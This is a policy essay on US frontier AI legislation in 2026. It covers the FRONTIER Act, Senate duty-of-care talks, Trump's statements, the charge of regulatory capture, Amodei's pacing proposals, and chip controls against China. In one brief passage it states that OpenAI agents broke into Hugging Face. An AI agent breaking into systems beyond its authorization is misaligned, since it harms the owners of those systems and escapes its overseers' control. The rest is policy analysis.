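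In the Senate, Klobuchar worked on a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the bill might appear as early as the following week. Sources told Semafor that a large part of the senators' motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go.

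*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, gives the best account of the negotiations. Under the terms being discussed, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a *duty of care*) and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release.

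A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required documents, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. But it gives companies less of the clarity that Obernolte and Trahan promise. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and a company might learn that its own reading was wrong only when an official or a judge disagreed.

The senators did not introduce the bill that month. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce it before the election.

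| Proposal | Main safety provisions | Who would act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Public safety plans, audits, licensed examiners, incident reports within 72 hours, emergency orders | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | House bill since July 23, 2026; not law by early December |
| Great American AI Act | Plans for catastrophic risks, incident reports, outside audits, federal model testing | Commerce Department's testing center; state attorneys general who opt in | Discussion draft of June 4, 2026; the FRONTIER Act took over its core |
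| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to shut down or restrict systems capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security | House bill since July 23, 2026; not law by early December |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Duty to take reasonable precautions, government tests, possible blocks on release | Commerce secretary and federal courts | Still in negotiation on September 29, 2026 |

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, proposed her own framework for frontier AI in the fall. Londono (2026) responded for the Cato Institute on October 9 in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and the industry if it replaced the states' separate rules. That is a notable concession from a libertarian critic of regulation. But the benefit he has in mind comes from having one set of rules, which a law with very weak safety duties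 could also provide.

### Too burdensome or too weak?

The FRONTIER Act would create a lot of paperwork. Each year, a very large developer would have to give the government or the public at least one audit report, two examiners' reports and its answers to them, four risk summaries and a renewed registration, plus a report on every new model. A startup that modifies someone else's published frontier model might also be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer, because the bill counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in later changes.

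The sponsors reply that they have spared smaller companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates" by tying coverage to large investments in AI. This is a good answer on cost, because a company in the top tier has spent at least $3.3 billion a year on average developing AI. Even if it paid $100 million a year to comply, that would be about 3 percent of its development budget.

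Delay would probably bother such a company more than cost, but the bill doesn't require any official or examiner to approve a model before its release. The developer can publish its risk report the day the model goes on sale, and the examiner's report might come months later. The sponsors protect innovation largely by leaving the release decision to the company, which worries people who want stricter rules.

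On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about the legislation they were drafting. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and examination of models before companies deploy them.

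The FRONTIER Act meets about half of that request. It requires audits, and the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety plans. But each company would still write its own plan and decide what level of danger was too high. An examiner would give an opinion, which the company could largely ignore except in an emergency. The bill also does not require anyone outside the company to test a model before release.

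Public Knowledge, a consumer group that signed the letter, nevertheless supports the bill. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Trahan said the sponsors had taken the group's criticisms of the June draft seriously. She called the result "the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced". Her claim is hard to accept literally, because Romney's bill would have let an official block a release after a review and Sanders's would require approval for every advanced model. It is fairer if she meant only bills with several sponsors from each party.

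*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praised the sponsors for turning a draft into a bill in seven weeks. Another essay there, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that they gave the new under secretary too few resources and predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". The July text supports this worry, because it gives the under secretary the power to license examiners, write rules and review accidents but authorizes no money beyond fees to cover the registration system. Trahan's November 19 revisions propose an Office of AI Security, which would still need a budget and experts.

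The same essay points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller companies that the government would not gradually extend the rules to them. But if more efficient training produced a dangerous model below the threshold, only Congress could bring it under the law.

Trahan's main reply to people who want a stronger bill is that time is short. "Congress needs to act before the next major incident," she said in the statement on Public Knowledge. But her bill would work rather slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing examiners, and the largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first license. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the government met its deadline, that requirement would probably begin in mid-2028. The commerce secretary could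 issue emergency orders from the first day, but at first without the examiners who are supposed to identify the emergencies.

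## The case against making safeguards the priority

President Trump thinks the government already has the power it needs, whereas Trahan wants Congress to act before the next major AI incident. On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senator Ted Cruz, and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, defend similar priorities in more conventional terms. They expect AI to make the country much richer, and they think heavy rules would slow its development and help China. Trump and Sacks add that existing law already covers many of the harms. Sacks also accuses the companies that ask for rules of hoping to profit from them.

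### Growth and the cost of delay

On September 29, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump promised to "never stifle" a technology he called "bigger than the industrial revolution". According to Rugaber and colleagues, spending on data centers has already sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and higher-income Americans, whose investments have grown, are spending more. People who own no shares have benefited less.

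Dario Amodei, whom Trump mocked in his September 14 post, has given a more moving reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about 3 million more deaths.

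That estimate assumes that holding back a model for six months delays the cures by six months. The real delay might be shorter, because new drugs also need clinical trials, which often take years however quickly a model proposes a molecule. The type of rule matters even more. The argument from growth is strong against a long pause like Sanders's, which could last for years, but weak against reporting and audits. A duty to report an accident within 72 hours, for example, would delay almost nothing.

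Cruz often cites the early internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration mostly left it alone, and American companies came to dominate it while European ones fell behind. Light regulation probably helped, though the United States also had more venture capital and a larger single market. But waiting to see what went wrong was less risky then, because a badly made website could not break into a hospital's computers on its own.

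Cruz also wants to loosen existing rules. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies testing AI products apply through the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the bill is a way to deregulate far beyond AI.

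A waiver makes sense when an old rule fits a new product badly, as when it assumes a person will read every medical scan. But very few federal rules deal with frontier models, so Cruz's SANDBOX Act would do little for or against safety testing, and a senator could vote for both it and the FRONTIER Act.

Johnson warned in 2025 that 50 different sets of state AI rules would harm national security. He has more influence over the outcome than Cruz or Sacks because he controls the House schedule. He joined Trump at the White House meeting with AI executives on September 29, and by early December he had not brought the FRONTIER Act to a vote.

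### Laws that already apply

In the September 14 post, Trump also wrote that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). It does have such power over many harms. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud is still committing fraud, and a bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers breaks the same law as one that discriminates without it. If Congress passed a separate AI law for each of these harms, companies would have to obey two sets of rules on the same subject.

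As an example, Trump said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. According to Boak, the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of the more advanced ones.

These actions support Trump's point, but they also show why a developer might want a statute. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the government's existing powers may be legally questionable, Congress did not design them for frontier models, and affected companies get no due process. A president could use such powers against a company whose chief executive had annoyed him. Conservatives usually dislike that kind of discretion, and the FRONTIER Act would limit it.

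Sacks puts more weight on product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products. He was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the heads of the two companies called for a slowdown in September, he told them to go ahead, writing that if they did not want superintelligence, they only had "to agree not to build it". But he told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process, arguing that liability and market pressure already discipline them.

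In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the public alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic." Developers know their models better than any official does, and a company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of.

American product liability law is less ready to restrain AI companies than Sacks suggests. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. As Constantin points out, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, so a victim will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would settle the question for AI in the United States, which gives anyone who expects product liability to restrain AI companies good reason to support it. The Act would still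 leave the problem of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

### Trump's words and his policy

Trump's language on AI changed repeatedly during the fall of 2026. On September 13 he said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but he was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026). The next day he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China.

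Mitchell reported that moments before that post, Vice President JD Vance had told reporters that the best way to regulate AI would be "a consensus between both Congress and the administration". These remarks did not change government policy. Trump's June order remained in force, and developers still did not have to take part.

The meeting with AI executives on September 29 had more effect. Trump promised no guardrails at the start of the day, but by the end he had signed the voluntary accord, whose text allows for later regulation. "They're going to be policing each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He also promised a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. The accord changed policy modestly because it gave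 the White House a list of promises to hold the companies to, although courts cannot enforce them.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He told Rugaber and colleagues that incidents like the summer's hacks would have greater consequences as models improved.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. This was also a change in policy, since it made a senior official responsible for the subject. But a task force can only coordinate agencies and use their existing powers, so it cannot make a company test a model unless a law already allows that. Its name is also misleading to readers of the Sanders bill, because Trump insists on calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

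In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A few days later he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. These statements changed the tone but placed no duty on any developer.

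Policy on China had changed earlier. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played it down at the time, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Trump's statements are easier to reconcile if "guardrails" means measures that a president controls, such as an accord, a task force or a deal with Xi, and "regulation" means a statute that would bind companies and his own officials. On that reading, he could accept much more caution from AI companies without signing the FRONTIER Act. He may also just have been speaking to different audiences.

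### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when he wrote that the company was scaring people to get rules that would hurt startups. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson expects an AI agency to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines. The board controlled American air routes and in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Large companies could easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but startups could not. Open models from companies such as Meta, which Erickson says trail the best closed models by about four months, might never catch up.

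Erickson also distrusts the proposed evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside AI companies, and named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as a suitable group. Erickson and Sacks object that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors. Erickson adds that those investors pay for much of the movement demanding regulation.

The column should be read with some care. Erickson writes that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it, and at least one detail about the investors is wrong. The column names Dustin Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021, but according to Anthropic's announcement, Jaan Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz participated. Both men invested in Anthropic and have given a lot of money to AI safety groups, so the column's general point about donors stands.

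Sacks also has a financial interest. The Revolving Door Project, a liberal watchdog, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Lighter rules could make those investments more valuable. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, Congress would have to ignore both Sacks and Amodei. It is more useful to look at what Amodei is asking for.

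### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei has asked for steadily stricter rules during 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed requiring testing and letting the government block the release of a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down. On November 30 he published an outline for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarized in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

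In that outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require companies to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Evaluators would also work inside each company with an employee's access, so they could see problems the company would rather not report.

The most unusual proposal is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps build a better one. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, so that people had time to find out whether it could be trusted with the work. The government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

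*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two other parts of Amodei's proposal that bear on the capture charge. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios. He also criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that it would cover developers of much weaker systems and favor companies with more money. EconoTimes does not identify who proposed the threshold. The figure matches the one in the Sanders bill and is a tenth of the one in the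 FRONTIER Act.

### Which companies would the rules hurt?

Sacks is right that a low threshold would hurt small developers. At a rental price of around $2 an hour for a modern AI chip, a training run of 10^25 operations costs very roughly $15 million. If audits cost $1.5 million a year, they would add 10 percent to the developer's training bill, compared with 0.1 percent for a company that spent $1.5 billion on a run a hundred times larger.

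Congress can mostly solve this by choosing a higher threshold or adding a test of company size, as the FRONTIER Act does for audits. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law, which also reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. A company trying to shut out startups would have little reason to support exempting them. But such rules would still cover rich newcomers and large companies that release open models, which are the rivals Anthropic has most reason to fear.

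The speed limit would constrain Anthropic too, probably before most other companies. If it applied only to the most capable models, rivals could keep working while Anthropic waited, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three quarters of the four-month lead that Erickson describes. If every company had to wait when it reached the same level, Anthropic would keep its place but would still have to slow down and wait longer for revenue from its next model.

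Anthropic has already accepted a weaker, voluntary version of a legally required wait. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed training its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expected no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. The voluntary steps therefore look fairly cheap, and are weak evidence of how the company would behave under a legal wait four to six times as long.

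The weakest part of Amodei's case is coordination between companies. In September he wrote that it would help, for antitrust reasons, if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions about pace. Sacks has good reason to be suspicious, since competitors who agree to release products more slowly can keep prices high and avoid being overtaken, and antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements. But his own advice has the same problem. He told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, which they could hardly do without talking to each other. A public law setting the pace for everyone would be safer than a private arrangement, because Congress would write the terms and courts could review them.

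Erickson emphasized that the September essay did not mention product liability, which he thought would cost Anthropic more than audits would. The November essay addresses this objection directly by proposing that companies remain open to lawsuits even when they follow the rules. Amodei's position on state law also fits the capture theory poorly, because an industry that wanted weak, uniform rules would usually ask Congress to override the states.

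The theory fits OpenAI's proposed framework better. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework described the displacement of state law in far more detail than the testing methods, thresholds and assessors that federal oversight would need to work. If Congress adopted it as written, companies could gain relief from state rules long before anyone was ready to test their models.

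Amodei's history also counts against a purely commercial explanation. He was writing about AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Lawfare notes that he left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers seriously enough. But a sincere founder can still come to favor rules that suit his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may mean what he writes but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow.

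### Advocates outside the companies

Many people outside the AI companies want stricter rules, whereas they should want weaker rules or none if the demand for safeguards were mainly a business strategy. Neither Sanders nor Hawley wants to enrich Anthropic, yet Sanders would require government approval for every advanced model and send violators to prison, and Hawley wants federal testers to have a company's model weights and training data.

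Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, starts from the risk of human extinction and proposes controlling when anyone in the country may develop AI above a given capability level. This goes further than making a company wait before it uses its own model.

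Some critics on the left want regulation but share Sacks's suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying the country needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Industry can capture regulation even when the people calling for it are sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Even if Sanders wins the argument for regulation, lobbyists could write the details.

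The details most open to that kind of influence are the computing threshold, the rules on who may serve as an evaluator, and any permission for companies to coordinate. Without having to decide whether Amodei is sincere, Congress could make his proposals much harder to use against smaller rivals by setting the threshold high, barring evaluators from taking money from a developer's investors, and keeping decisions about pace with a public official.

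### Divided Republicans

Republicans disagree about how much to trust the companies and how much to believe their warnings. Trump distrusts Amodei, whom he accused of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", but is content to let Amodei and his competitors police one another. Vance wants an agreement with Congress. Thune would accept guardrails against the most serious threats. Even Cruz, who blocked Warner's testing bill in September, was then negotiating a bill that could require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

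Hawley and Bannon distrust the companies but believe at least some of the warnings, so they want the government to step in. Erickson distrusts both the companies and their warnings. He treats the alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as part of a campaign, citing the fact that 76 percent of sampled accounts that shared Coxon's post were foreign. This is weak evidence because most X users live outside the United States.

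Erickson prefers liability as a remedy because it grows with the damage a product does and does not require a company to hire auditors. Hawley also prefers lawsuits to a licensing agency. They could therefore support the same liability bill, even though they disagree about whether the danger is real or Anthropic is exaggerating it. Sacks would be harder to persuade, since he thinks product liability is already sufficient.

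## Whether safeguards would help China catch up

American politicians cite China both for and against AI safeguards. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott said at Hawley's hearing that the United States had to keep innovating or fall behind. Romney criticizes the government for selling chips to China, and Sanders wants the two countries to agree to stop racing.

The argument against safeguards is that safety rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on at the same speed, and that this shrinks the American lead, which is more dangerous than having weaker safety rules. All of these claims must be true for the conclusion to follow, and some have much better evidence than others.

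### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Other estimates differ widely. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and thinks the gap is widening. The news site The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points to independent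 measurements that show a roughly constant gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

These estimates conflict less than they seem, because a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have been 8 points, or about four months, behind on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, so a model 8 points behind it would have a score only 5 percent lower.

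Estimates of China's lag also depend on the method, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American companies release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if we count from the January model, which it has overtaken, but only three months behind if we count from the June model, which still scores higher. Fitting a smooth line through the American scores gives a lag of about five and a half months.

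Seven months is a reasonable working figure for released models. Companies in either country may have better ones that they have not released.

### What testing would cost, compared with a pause

The main proposals would delay American companies by very different amounts.

| Proposal | Delay | What has to wait | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None, except in an emergency | Nothing | None |
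| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | At least 21 days | Release | About 10 percent |
| Romney's 2024 bill | Up to 90 days for a first review | Release | Up to 42 percent |
| Amodei's November outline | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | 28 to 42 percent each time |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Until a new department is staffed and has written rules | Training above the threshold | No limit |

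The percentages for Warner's and Romney's bills probably overstate the loss. A company waiting to release one model can use it in-house and train the next, so its technology keeps improving. The company loses some revenue, and its customers get the model later. Chinese developers who want to copy the model's answers also have to wait for its release.

Amodei's wait would slow development directly. A company that built two much stronger models in a year might wait up to 180 days in total, which is most of the current US lead over China. It would lose less progress than that, since its engineers could keep working with older AI tools.

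The money that safeguards cost matters less than the time they take. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would probably take only a few percent of a top-tier company's development budget, and that expense could hardly erase a seven-month lead.

A pause would reduce the American lead much more. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a seven-month halt would eliminate it, and the pause in the Sanders bill has no end date. The China argument is therefore strong against a long American pause, weaker against Amodei's speed limit, and very weak against reporting duties and short tests. Politicians who use it against "regulation" in general treat all these measures as the same.

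### Would Chinese developers keep their pace?

Since 2023, China has required many of its companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though officials look mainly at political content. Chinese developers have still stayed within a year or so of the frontier, which suggests that some kinds of review are compatible with fast progress.

It is hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on American models. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory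 names six Chinese AI firms*.

Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China catch up. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official works for a government that is trying to restrict distillation, and the other two may want to protect the developers' reputation. None of them gave a measurement that would settle the matter.

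The LessWrong essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) connects this to safeguards by focusing on how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what China gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. It argues that distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

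If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they could catch up with the last American model during a pause but would then find it hard to go much further. If most of their progress is homegrown, they could overtake the Americans. Either way, the United States would probably lose most of its lead in a long pause without an agreement.

### Is a smaller lead more dangerous?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on November 20 that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The lead can help. If an American model finds a security flaw in software that banks use, engineers have several months to fix it before a Chinese model of the same ability can find it. Losing three weeks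 of that time would do some harm, and losing all of it could be disastrous.

A lead over China doesn't protect Americans from American models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and they would have been just as dangerous if China had been two years behind. Testing models before release could also make the lead more useful, because the government would learn of their abilities sooner and could warn banks earlier.

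Some safeguards would help preserve the US lead. Spies who stole a model's weights could erase seven months of that lead in a day, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain publicly how they prevent such thefts. The effect of Warner's bill is less clear, because the NSA's copy would give spies another target.

### Limiting chips while regulating at home

To address the concern that safeguards would help China catch up, Romney wants to pair them with limits on chip sales, and Slotkin wants to keep the most powerful chips from reaching China while pausing advanced development at home. Warner believes the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race, according to PBS News. Amodei has made the clearest argument for combining restrictions on China with a slower pace at home. In a post quoted by Newsweek, he wrote that chip controls, a crackdown on distillation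 and better laboratory security could "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing".

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. If American rules delay American companies by two months and tighter chip controls delay Chinese companies by two months, the American lead stays the same.

The seven-month lead already reflects the chip controls that began in 2022, so the government would have to tighten those controls or enforce them better to make up for new safety rules. Restrictions also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. Bessent thinks those companies are "probably many years behind", which would leave the United States plenty of time, but as a member of the administration he has reasons to sound confident about its policy.

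The Trump administration bans exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, but licenses exports of the older H200. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips still weren't reaching China, and Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few of them. Romney's complaint that the US sold China the chips it needed therefore describes the policy better than it describes recent H200 sales. However, Nvidia had sold China weaker AI chips for years, and others have smuggled in some of the best ones.

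Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot buy. A laboratory in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any hardware. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit this, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries now have to identify their end users. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

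Democrats had been asking for a tougher policy. When Xi visited Washington in September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey to pressure Trump, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Slotkin's ban on sales of powerful chips would go further than current policy if it included the H200. Even then, it would be a poor way to offset her pause, because the pause would stop the leading American developers at once, while the ban would slow Chinese developers over months and years as their existing chips age. Warner can argue more easily for combining safeguards with chip controls because a 21-day test needs much less to offset it.

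### The chip controls in the defense bill

Congress is close to writing tighter chip controls into law. On December 8, 2026, Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, released the final House text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes three export control measures, and the House could vote on it as soon as that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of December 8 the House had not voted, and the bill would also need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

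The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law this month, the ban would last until at least about mid-2028, when Trump will still be president. He could not lift it before then in a trade deal with Xi unless Congress changed the law. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

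Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but it would still stop exports of several critical tools. He added that the legislation would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. That would make the November rule harder to undo, since a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

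In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove a proposal similar to these measures, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the three new measures to this year's bill, and China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The House passed an earlier version of the bill that month by only 216 to 212, largely because Democrats opposed Trump's war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason.

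Support for the chip measures grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December. They asked whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China and what ties he had to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the three measures shortly before the hearing, The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

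None of the three measures would require American developers to test models or report accidents. If the bill passes, Congress will have enacted the part of Amodei's plan that slows China without the part that makes American AI safer. That would weaken the claim that competition with China rules out safeguards, because American companies would be better protected from that competition than they are now.

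### Rules agreed with China

An agreement with China would address the China argument more directly, because developers in both countries would slow down or take precautions together. Biden's officials held a formal AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September, the two governments held the first formal AI dialogue of Trump's second term, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

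*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi asked at the White House that month for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits. The two leaders still agreed to a safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

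The US and Chinese leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that both sides thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He later spoke of "joint guardrails", again without specifying any, according to *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*. Undefined guardrails don't require Chinese companies to do anything, so they can't yet reassure American senators who worry about falling behind.

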